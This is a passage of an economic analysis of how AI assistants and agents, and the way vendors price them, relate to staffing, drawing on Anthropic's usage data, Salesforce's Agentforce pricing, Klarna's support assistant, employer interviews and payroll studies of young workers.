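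Anthropic sells Claude both by the token and by flat subscription, so whether it gains from such heavy use depends on how the customer pays.

### A seller measuring its own product

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. The company benefits if businesses believe that Claude can do whole tasks, and also if workers and governments believe that people remain in charge. Anthropic chose what to count, and a competitor or a trade union might have asked different questions, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. In an account of a pilot program for outside researchers, Anthropic acknowledges that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions".

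In the pilot, three outside groups wrote their own questions about Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the groups aggregated results. Under its contracts, Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block them for being inconvenient.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University studied 249,834 chat conversations from April and May 2026, using a scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. They found that a person led the work in 72 percent of conversations, while AI worked with minimal or no human input in 18.2 percent.

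That is far below the 45 percent of app conversations that Anthropic had classified as automated six months earlier. People's habits may have changed a little, but the different scales probably explain most of the gap. If a manager writes "turn these notes into a two-page memo, with the budget first", Anthropic might classify the conversation as directive because Claude does the whole task. On the Stanford scale, the same conversation might count as led by the person, because the manager decided what the memo should contain.

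The Stanford results also show that how people use a single product depends on the task. AI worked largely alone in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations and 53.3 percent of those about converting documents to another format. People evidently do hand whole tasks to a chat app, though they more often stay involved.

The outside study still has the problem of letting a model do the classifying. The Stanford researchers tested each question on ten public conversations, and at first Claude's labels matched theirs only 56 percent of the time. They reworded the questions until all the labels matched, but this is a weak test because they used the same ten conversations throughout. Anthropic reports that some questions in the pilot worked well on the public conversations but gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers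 can't read the conversations behind the totals.

The Stanford sample also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, so it can't be used to check the 0.37-point gap. Anthropic's analysis is still the only source for that comparison.

### Records from Cursor and GitHub

Researchers can use public software projects to study coding agents without relying on the seller's classifications. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, added an agent in late 2024 and later made it the default. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found that they produced code faster for a while, but their code became more complex in the long run. The results were similar whether projects adopted Cursor before or after the agent's release, and before or after it became the default.

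This is weak evidence against the idea that a default changes everything. Projects that had adopted Cursor early could also use the agent once it arrived, so the groups overlap. In addition, the study measured speed and complexity, which could stay the same while programmers write less of the code themselves. Records of GitHub Copilot are even less useful for comparing designs. The same paper cites a study of Copilot's internal data that found a 6.5 percent rise in accepted code changes, but this measures the effect of having any assistant.

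Quispe and Xu's study of Claude Code on GitHub comes closer to isolating what an agent adds. ChatGPT and Copilot had been widely available for over two years before any developer in the study adopted Claude Code, so the changes around adoption are unlikely to come from first-time access to AI. The study also compares early adopters with later ones, which accounts for changes that affected everyone.

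In the month a developer adopted Claude Code, the number of languages completely new to them rose by 1.2, about four times the usual rate. Claude Code normally adds its name to the changes it helps make. When Quispe and Xu excluded these labeled changes, about two thirds of the rise in the total number of languages remained. The developers' own work apparently also spread to more languages, although some may have removed the label from Claude's work.

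Quispe and Xu describe this as a wider range of production, not of skill. A Python programmer who releases a program in Rust with Claude's help may be unable to write Rust alone. As with Anthropic's records, people chose the tool themselves, so the direction of causation remains uncertain. Both researchers had positions at GitHub, which sells a competing product, so they had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

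The agent augments the programmer by making new work possible, but it substitutes for a Rust specialist whom the company would otherwise have hired. The same is true outside software companies, as in Anthropic's example of a lawyer who uses Claude Code to build a tool that finds missing clauses in contracts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent for people in software jobs.

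The usage record includes the lawyer's session but not the firm's decision not to hire a programmer. Evidence of that decision has to come from employers. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) includes interviews with customers, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's own hiring.

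## Two company cases, Salesforce and Klarna

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. In about two years, it has charged for its AI agent product, Agentforce, by the conversation, by the action, by the employee, by the resolution and at a fixed fee. Agentforce improved over that time but did broadly the same job, so its history is the nearest thing to a real-world test of whether the way an agent is priced affects staffing. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an example of a buyer that built its own support assistant on OpenAI's models instead of using a ready-made agent.

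### Many ways to pay for one product

Salesforce announced Agentforce in September 2024 at $2 per conversation. Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* quotes a Capgemini marketing architect who thought this simple price ended up "limiting flexibility and obscuring costs". Ian Gotts, who runs the software company Elements.cloud, said in April 2025 that buyers wanted caps and predictable returns, and that nobody wanted to hand out "a blank cheque".

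In May 2025, Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which customers spend at a rate of $0.10 per action, such as updating a record (Salesforce, 2025). It later added other pricing metrics. The table applies the list prices to the imaginary support firm, assuming that the agent attempts all 60,000 monthly cases, takes five actions on each and resolves half.

| Introduced | What the customer pays for | List price | Firm's monthly bill |
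|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Each conversation | $2 | $120,000 |
| May 2025 | Each action | $0.10 | $30,000 |
| June 2025 | Each employee who has AI tools | From $125 a month | From $12,500 for 100 staff |
| Late 2025 | Unlimited use for two or three years | Negotiated | The same however much it uses |
| July 2026 | Each resolution | $2 | $60,000 |
| September 2026 | Each employee, with some credits included | $195 to $550 a month | $19,500 to $55,000 for 100 staff |

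Unlike the other prices, the $125 per-employee add-on buys staff unmetered use of AI that helps them with their own work, according to Salesforce. The 2026 editions, also priced per employee, add the workplace chat app Slack, analytics and a stock of credits for agents. The most expensive edition comes with 2.75 million credits, enough for 137,500 actions. At five actions a case, the support firm would use them up in about two weeks.

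The switch from charging per conversation to charging per action also cut the price sharply for many customers. If the agent resolves only the easy half of the cases, it frees about 33 people, who cost $135,300 a month. The firm would keep only $15,300 of that at $2 per conversation, but $105,300 at $0.10 per action. The two prices are equal only when a conversation takes 20 actions. So even if customers had cut staff after May 2025, the cause could have been the lower bill rather than the change in what they were charged for. HubSpot's switch to charging per resolution has the same problem.

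Salesforce also added new pricing metrics without dropping the old ones. In October 2026, Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) found that the company was selling Agentforce by credits, conversations, users and resolutions at the same time. Its customers never all moved from one metric to another on a single date.

The pricing metric increasingly depends on how much the AI does alone. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Salesforce's pricing separated two kinds of agent. The more autonomous kind uses up credits when it reaches Salesforce through an MCP server, a standard connection between AI agents and other software. Customers on different metrics may therefore be using different products, as buyers of Fin and Copilot are.

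### Why Salesforce went back to fixed fees

In late 2025, Salesforce began promoting its Agentic Enterprise License Agreement (AELA), the change that attracted the most attention. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes the agreement as unlimited use of Agentforce and some other products for a fixed fee over two or three years.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said the reason was customer demand. He told investors that December that the company had started out talking about a price per conversation, "but customers have pushed for more flexibility" (TechRadar, *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*). Miguel Milano, the chief revenue officer, said customers had asked for the AELA so they could avoid paying by consumption. Both explanations concern customers' software budgets, not their staffing.

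CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* reports that Salesforce sold only 16 AELAs in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and had about 100 more under discussion. By comparison, it had closed more than 9,500 paid Agentforce deals since launch. Each AELA was worth millions of dollars, so these contracts mattered to revenue despite their small number, but they are weak evidence about the typical customer.

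Milano also said Salesforce could accept losses on customers who used the agents very heavily. TechRadar's *Salesforce says it's OK with losing money on AI agents* quotes his reasoning: "then I have another 20 years to monetize that customer". Salesforce expects these customers to be its happiest and hopes to charge them more later. A seller with this strategy may encourage buyers to replace workers even if its contract pays nothing extra for each case the agent takes over.

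The AELA, which TechRadar calls seat-based, charges a fixed fee, so the agent can take over any number of cases at no extra charge. Like the support firm's flat monthly fee, this gives a buyer at least as much reason to hand work to the agent as a price per conversation would. The return to fixed fees is therefore poor evidence that Salesforce's customers had lost interest in replacing people.

TechRadar nevertheless inferred from the change that companies were buying AI to improve their workers' output "rather than replace them entirely", and that Salesforce could charge per seat because its customers weren't cutting many seats. Milano had said that in most companies "humans are also going to increase". StatementDog's Chinese-language summary of the same investor call, *賽富時 (CRM) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, includes a question about customers that shrink their teams. Salesforce answered that those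 customers could convert their licenses, and that for the time being both the number of users and the price per user were rising.

Salesforce gave that answer while trying to reassure investors. Benioff spent part of the call disputing a "false narrative" that AI would destroy the market for the company's software. A rising number of users also doesn't mean that customers employ more people. Suppose a bank has 1,000 support staff, of whom 600 have Salesforce licenses. If it cuts the team to 900 and increases the number with licenses to 800, Salesforce gains 200 users even though the bank employs 100 fewer people.

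The prediction that per-user pricing would become the norm also held for only about seven months. In mid-2026, Salesforce launched Help Agent, a ready-made support agent. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* gives the price as $2 per resolution. Salesforce charges nothing if the person seeking help asks for a human or gives negative feedback. Constellation Research thinks Salesforce wants buyers to compare the cost of digital labor with that of human labor.

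Martin reads the new price as a sign that Salesforce trusts its agent to succeed often enough to be profitable. Peter Chittum, the editor of the same publication, adds that the model must also be cheap to run. On this view, a better and cheaper agent made the outcome price possible. Customers who cut staff after July 2026 might then have done so even if Salesforce had kept charging by the conversation, because the agent was better.

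### The "digital labor" pitch

Salesforce's sales language changed less than its prices. It announced Flex Credits as a way to "accelerate the digital labor revolution" and offered customers "limitless digital labor capacity". Five months later, Salesforce (2025) promoted an "Agentic Enterprise" in which AI "doesn't replace people, it elevates them". On the December call, Milano again described Salesforce as "the platform for digital labor".

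The September 2026 editions contain messages about both replacing and assisting workers. Salesforce advertises Help Agent as a way to "scale global service without scaling headcount", and on the same page offers an assistant to "supercharge every rep". The first is a promise to substitute software for workers, even if nobody loses a job. Salesforce also advertises a separate feature that helps managers "staff smarter and cut costs".

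Salesforce's Flex Agreement, introduced in May 2025, fits a pitch for either replacing or assisting workers, because it lets customers convert user licenses into credits for agents and back again. At that year's list prices, converting ten of the most expensive licenses, at $550 each, would provide enough credits for 55,000 actions a month. At five actions a case, an agent could attempt 11,000 cases a month. If it resolved half of them, it would do the work of about nine of the support firm's employees.

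The firm could therefore replace nearly ten people without spending more on software, and Salesforce would lose no revenue. Intercom made a similar change to its contracts when customers had bought too many seats. Such terms remove much of the seller's reason to protect seats, but they don't give it a reason to cut them, because customers can convert to seats just as easily as from them.

### Salesforce's own support team

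The best-known staffing figure in this case concerns Salesforce itself. Around the start of September 2025, Benioff said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a fall of about 44 percent, because "I need less heads".

Many headlines described this as 4,000 layoffs, but Salesforce said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to replace every support engineer who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into areas such as sales and professional services. Those transfers leave most of the 4,000 positions unexplained. Presumably some people resigned and some lost their jobs, but Salesforce gave no breakdown.

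Salesforce's later figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the job cut Agentforce could account for. When Salesforce launched Help Agent, it reported that Agentforce had handled 4.3 million inquiries on its help site and resolved 70 percent of them. If that took about 20 months, Agentforce resolved roughly 150,000 inquiries a month. That is about 38 a month for each of the 4,000 positions cut, or fewer than two per working day.

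Technical support for business software can be slow, and a worker may realistically settle only two difficult cases a day. But the questions an AI agent can settle alone are probably the quick ones, and some of the people asking them would otherwise have searched the help pages instead of contacting support. At the imaginary support firm's rate of 600 cases a month per worker, 150,000 resolutions would replace only 250 people. The agent probably did reduce the need for support staff, but it is hard to attribute the whole cut to it on these numbers.

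Whatever the true number is, it isn't evidence about the effect of the price metric, because Salesforce doesn't pay itself $2 per conversation. It pays for computing and for access to other companies' models, and it can move the employees it no longer needs into selling the product. An ordinary customer has neither advantage. Unlike other employers, Salesforce also benefits from publicity about a large cut to its own support team, because the cut advertises the agent.

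### Whether customers' staffing followed the price

Salesforce has not published customers' headcounts by type of contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether staffing changed when the metric did. It has mostly published figures on use. In MarketBeat's transcript of the December 2025 call, *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Benioff said that the retailer Williams-Sonoma's agent handled about 60 percent of its chats and that the number of customers running Agentforce had risen 70 percent in a quarter. He did not say how many people Williams-Sonoma employed to answer chats before or after it adopted the agent.

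Revenue gives a rough idea of how large the effect could have been. Agentforce was then bringing in about $540 million a year from roughly 9,500 paid deals, or about $57,000 per deal. At $2 per conversation, that amount pays for around 2,400 conversations a month, the work of four people at the support firm. At $0.10 per action and five actions per conversation, it pays for about 9,500 conversations a month, the work of 16 people. Both figures assume the agent resolved every conversation.

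Most customers in late 2025 were apparently buying too little automation to change a large company's payroll, although the average hides a few very large customers, and part of the money came from per-user licenses, which don't buy conversations. Agentforce would therefore have been an unlikely cause of any sharp change in most customers' headcounts that year, under any metric.

By late 2026 the amounts were much larger, and Salesforce was publishing less about them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that Agentforce's annual revenue had passed $1.5 billion by the second quarter of Salesforce's 2027 financial year. In its December 2, 2026 results, Salesforce omitted that figure and instead reported 7.2 billion "Agentic Work Units", or tasks its agents had completed in the quarter.

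The units must be far smaller than a support case, although their name suggests a comparison with human work. An employee who closes 600 cases a month closes 1,800 in a quarter, so 7.2 billion cases would be a quarter's work for four million people. The new count shows that customers are using the agents more, but readers can't convert it into jobs without knowing what one unit is.

Surveys of Salesforce's market don't show what buyers plan for their payrolls. *Salesforce Bundles AI, Slack, and Tableau Into Three New Edition Tiers* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses a survey of 833 software buyers to explain the September editions. Of those buyers, 47.9 percent said better integration made them confident about spending, the same share named faster results, and 42.4 percent named a lower total cost of ownership. Total cost of ownership normally means the cost of buying and running the software, so a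 buyer could care a great deal about it without planning to cut or expand the payroll.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna decided on its own initiative to have AI answer its customers. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents, resolved problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for human agents, and would add an estimated $40 million to profit that year.

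Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of how many full-time agents would do the same work, not a count of people who left. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for some 2,600 people. The lower figure is reasonable if we assume that agents handle several chats at once, or that many of the assistant's conversations would never have reached a person.

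Most of those people didn't work for Klarna. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said at the time that outsourcing companies employed its support agents, about 3,000 on average, and that in the short term they would move to those companies' other clients. The assistant was therefore handling two-thirds of the chats but doing the work of less than a quarter of the agents. Agents also answered phone calls and harder questions, as one would expect if AI takes the easy cases first.

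Klarna didn't disclose in its announcement how much it paid OpenAI. Companies that build on OpenAI's models normally pay by the token, so Klarna probably carried the risk that the assistant would fail and kept any savings on outsourced agents.

### Klarna's headcount and its return to human support

Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 people at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that it had fallen to 2,907. That is a decline of 47 percent in under three years, mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left.

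The support assistant can't directly explain the fall in Klarna's headcount, because the 700 outsourced agents were never part of it. Klarna said that AI let it do without new hires in other departments too, which may well be true. But it also had other reasons to cut costs. It had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investors were turning against loss-making technology companies.

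The Guardian put Klarna's average pay per employee at $126,000 in 2022 and $203,000 in late 2025. Multiplying those figures by headcount suggests that the total wage bill fell by only about 15 percent while the number of employees nearly halved. Klarna may have shared its savings with the staff who stayed, or lost more of its lower-paid people, or both.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight when it organized customer service, and that this had lowered quality. The company wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. It began a trial in which people would answer customers from home on flexible hours, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber.

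Many reports overstated this change by calling it a reversal. The trial started with two people. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant did the work of 853 agents, more than when it launched, and the company's headcount had continued to fall. Klarna no longer wanted to offer only the cheapest possible service, but it still used AI for most of the work. These figures end in late 2025, so they don't show whether the trial grew into a larger return to human support during 2026.

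### Comparing the two

The seller and the buyer played nearly opposite roles in these cases. Salesforce sold a finished product and pitched it strongly as digital labor, but its executives attributed its pricing changes to what customers would accept. Klarna started with a general-purpose model that OpenAI also sold to companies building assistants for their staff. Klarna made the product decisions that matter for staffing, including having the assistant serve customers directly instead of giving it to human agents as a copilot.

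OpenAI seems to have had little influence on that decision beyond making a capable model and selling it cheaply enough. Afterwards, OpenAI used Klarna's experience to pitch to other buyers, publishing it as a customer story with the 700 agents in the title.

Klarna shows that a company can replace support work without a vendor selling it AI priced by outcome. Salesforce shows that a company can sell AI by the seat while shrinking one of its own teams. But we can't learn from either case how often such things happen, or how large an effect pricing has when everything else stays the same.

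Salesforce and Klarna are also unusual companies. Journalists wrote about them because their numbers were dramatic, and a firm that bought an agent and kept all its support staff would have made no headlines. Both companies stood to gain from reporting large numbers. Salesforce was selling the agent, and Klarna was preparing for a stock market listing in September 2025, when investors would reward signs that it could grow without hiring.

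Salesforce could learn more from its own contracts than outsiders can from either company's story. When a customer uses the Flex Agreement to convert licenses into credits, Salesforce has a dated record of money moving from employees' software to agents. Comparing those records with the customer's payroll would show whether staff left before the conversion or in the months after it. If most left before, customers were only using the flexible contract to adjust to cuts they had made for other reasons.

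## What employers report and what employment records show

Researchers have rarely been able to match an employer's AI contracts with its payroll. Some have asked employers how AI changed their hiring, and others have followed payrolls without knowing what software each employer used.

### Fewer hires, few layoffs

For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. About two thirds of the companies reported hiring less because of AI. Only two described people losing their jobs because automation had eliminated their positions. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that ten had hired more, mainly to roll out the tools. Most of the reduced hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from companies that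 didn't replace people who resigned.

According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), of the AI uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly helped employees, mostly by removing tedious work. Only 1 percent gave employees more time off.

A tool that appears to augment workers by raising their output can also lead a company to stop hiring. One company introduced a tool that checks documents against its approval rules. It hoped to double the number of documents each reviewer handled, and it planned to cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. The expected savings proved hard to achieve. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and few wanted twice the work for the same pay. Managers considered giving reviewers gift cards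 to get them to work faster.

Start-ups built around AI described the largest effects. Six of them estimated that, on average, they would need four times as many employees without it. On that estimate, a start-up with 10 people has avoided hiring 30. But it might not have had the money to pay 40 people, so some of those 30 jobs might never have existed. Any estimate of avoided hiring depends on a guess about how many people the company would otherwise have employed.

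Contractors lost work sooner than employees did. Nine companies had cut outside contracts for services such as software development, customer support and legal work, often with suppliers abroad. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. Like Klarna's outsourced support agents, these people were never on the payroll of the companies that used their services.

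Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for their range, not to represent the economy. All of them were using Claude, so the sample leaves out companies that tried it and gave up. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many US employers are hiring less.

The result of Anthropic's study also looks very different from that of Gartner's 2026 survey, in which about 80 percent of executives at large companies that were testing or using automation reported workforce reductions. The two results may be closer than they seem, because a company that leaves vacancies unfilled also ends up with a smaller workforce. Five companies in Anthropic's study had also dismissed employees for firmly refusing to use AI, not because AI had taken over their work.

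### Automation from above and experiments from below

Anthropic distinguishes top-down automation from bottom-up experimentation. The document tool is an example of top-down automation, since managers picked a process and set out to run it with fewer people. In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI. For example, a chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience built a program to monitor filtration rates, and a former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles.

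Employees who experiment with AI can keep the time they save. One executive found that staff were hiding how much AI helped them so they could walk their dogs in the ten hours a week it saved. If four such employees gave up that time, the company would gain 40 hours a week and could in principle do without a fifth person, but it can't plan around hours it doesn't know about. A paralegal whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners wouldn't explain the method to them either.

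Managers who run top-down automation projects can measure the savings, but they usually need the experts whose work they want to automate to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating to building one's own coffin. Faisal reports that top-down projects could provoke resistance from experts and fears about job security and surveillance.

Interviewees also gave practical reasons for not automating things they could have. A large law firm considered building its own recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea because ready-made software cost $30 to $100 a month and the firm would have had to maintain its own version. An equipment manufacturer could easily have used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, but gave up because it had no support staff who spoke them.

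The uses that interviewees rated most valuable tended to involve reorganizing work. A construction company's project manager used to phone each site every morning and write up a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the manager spends the time discussing more important problems with the clients. Other companies merged jobs, for example by having one person find a customer, make the sale and look after the account. Merging jobs this way could leave a company with fewer salespeople, whereas the construction company still has the same number of project managers.

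In *Humans in the Loop*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, Armstrong and Shah (2026) credit employers with a similar influence on the outcome. They studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Workers there were moving from doing tasks to supervising them, as Alibaba's support staff did when they monitored an AI agent's chats. The most mature projects often needed support and feedback from people who knew the work well. Bottom-up uses of AI gave workers freedom, but the benefits varied so widely that companies found them hard to measure.

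Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers, "and even the designers of generative AI tools", have substantial discretion over the skills that jobs require. This is some of the most direct interview evidence that product design matters. But they infer it from differences in how companies used the technology, and they studied the quality of jobs, not the number. A company employs one person whether the job is tediously checking an AI's output or doing the more interesting work of fixing its mistakes. Google helped fund the research, but a finding that design matters doesn't obviously favor a seller of AI.

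Neither set of interviews can show what is typical. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is better suited to that because it samples businesses across the country. In its first detailed questions on AI, from the winter of 2023–24, many businesses that used AI reported having it do tasks that workers used to do, but few reported cutting employment. Those answers predate most of the AI agents on sale in 2026.

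### Why layoff counts miss reduced hiring

With its copilot, the imaginary support firm can do the same work with 87 people instead of 100, or 15 percent more work with all 100. Outsiders will see different results depending on how the firm uses that capacity.

| What the firm does | Layoffs | Change in the firm's headcount | Where the effect would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 13 people | 13 | −13 | Layoff counts and payroll records |
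| Doesn't replace the next 13 who leave | 0 | −13 | Payroll records |
| Takes on 15 percent more cases with the same staff | 0 | 0 | The hiring plan, or a comparison with similar firms |
| Keeps its 100 staff and ends a contract for 13 outside workers | 0 | 0 | The contractor's payroll, possibly in another country |

If 30 of the firm's employees leave in a normal year, it can shrink to 87 in a little over five months without dismissing anyone. Dismissals can bring severance pay and bad publicity, so a firm that isn't in a hurry has good reason to wait.

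The effect in the third row is the hardest to detect because no employee left, no vacancy stayed open and the payroll didn't change. Without the copilot, the firm would have needed 115 people, so 15 jobs were never created. Most of the reduced hiring in Anthropic's interviews was of this type. The finance chief of ServiceNow, a business software company, described the same effect in October 2026, telling investors that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

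### Young workers in US payroll records

Payroll records can reveal hires that never happened if researchers compare groups of workers whose employment would otherwise have been expected to follow similar paths. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with data from ADP, a payroll provider. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divide them into five groups.

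| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | About −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

The study's main estimate is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as young workers' employment in other occupations. For every 100 young people working in exposed occupations when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. At the other occupations' growth rate, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 21 jobs, or 19 percent of 110. Only about half of it is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that exposed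 occupations missed.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more young people leaving, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way. These results and the lack of any sign of economy-wide job losses fit the interviews well.

The employment records don't establish that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that they do. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back on hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. But the gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or account for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

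Education is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, so a poor job market for young graduates would look much like an effect of AI. Controlling for each occupation's education level shrinks the estimates. That may mean AI isn't responsible, or AI may affect these occupations because they rely on formal education, which teaches a lot of the written-down knowledge that language models reproduce well. The data can't separate the two explanations.

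Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the Covid-19 pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back near their earlier relative position, so the later fall took them below it.

ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the US economy, and using a fixed set of firms leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. The gap is smaller in national surveys. Tucker (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in US government records, though some of those trends may also have begun before ChatGPT.

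### Automated use and the jobs that shrank

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people mainly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

For that comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's labels, which classify conversations with Claude as automated or augmented use. Their main results rely on a March 2025 release that covered only Claude's consumer app. If app users mostly hand over bookkeeping tasks, every bookkeeper in the ADP sample is counted in an "automated" occupation, even if their employer bought an AI assistant or no AI. They repeated the analysis with later releases that include API use, but those also describe occupations, not particular employers.

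The nature of the work could explain both the label and the lost jobs. Tasks that follow written rules are easier to hand over, and firms have often hired beginners to do them. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations that depend on this codified knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job. A copilot might reduce the number of junior bookkeepers a firm needs almost as much as an agent would. The result is consistent with the view that designing products to replace workers reduces employment, but it doesn't come from a comparison of designs.

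### Studies that find less

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looked at unemployment instead of payrolls. They found no systematic increase among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022. The Decoder reports that their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point. Hiring appeared to have slowed among people aged 22 to 25, whose rate of finding a job in exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, or 14 percent, which was barely statistically significant.

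Unemployment is a poor way to detect missing entry-level jobs. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. The graduate might also take a job in a shop or return to college, and so not count as unemployed at all. McCrory said in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labor market (Fortune, 2026). That statement is therefore compatible with a large effect on a small group.

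The best-known evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. Many employers encouraged workers to use AI chatbots, and users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. But chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

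Even if employers had used the entire 3 percent saving to reduce hiring, a team of 100 would have had only three fewer people, a change that would be hard to see. The Danish surveys are also from 2023 and 2024, when workers mainly had chatbots that answered questions. The study is good evidence that widespread use of an assistant can leave pay and hours almost unchanged for two years, but it doesn't cover what happened after companies began buying agents.

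Studies of whole industries may also give different results from studies of young workers. Johnston and Makridis (2026), using US data through 2024, find that employment rose more in sectors more exposed to AI. An industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners, as one AI company has done.

### Anthropic's own staff

In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of their own employer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent between early 2025 and 2026. The junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Over the same period, employees handed much more work to agents. By August, these agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked.

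The number of junior jobs at Anthropic probably grew even though their share of staff fell. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that the company tripled in size in a year, and *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026) reports that technical staff went from 61 to 56 percent of the total. Suppose the company started with 100 employees, of whom 61 were technical and 13 of those junior. With 300 employees and the later percentages, it would have 168 technical staff, about 24 of them junior. Junior jobs would have nearly doubled while the company tripled. A count of layoffs would not have shown the fall in the junior share, and a count of junior employees would have shown an increase.

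Managers gave some direct evidence that AI played a part. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The junior share could also fall for reasons unrelated to agents, because a famous and fast-growing company can attract experienced applicants who would once have gone elsewhere.

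The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how much labor the agents replaced. Agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. An engineer who starts six agents and checks on each in turn hasn't necessarily done seven people's work. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Engineers' code submissions rose fivefold in six months, but Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that more code isn't necessarily better code. They did find that individual employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between different employees.

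Anthropic could also move people to new tasks more easily than most employers can, because it is tripling in size and has plenty of other work to offer. In the spring of 2026, a product design team that wrote short texts for the company's website began using AI for them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A support department with a fixed number of cases may have no other work to give its staff.

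Outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article that quotes them and notes that Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. Investors may like to hear that a company can grow with fewer junior staff, and customers may see that as a reason to buy Claude. Anthropic therefore has more reason than most employers to attribute its hiring figures to AI, though the figures themselves could still be accurate.

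### What the employer bought

None of these studies can link an employer's staffing to how it was charged for AI. The ADP records contain job titles, ages and pay, but not software purchases. The Danish surveys asked about employers' chatbot policies, so they can distinguish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use from those that didn't, but not assistants from agents or per-seat from per-token pricing. At Anthropic the product is known, but the company supplies it to itself, as Salesforce does with Agentforce.

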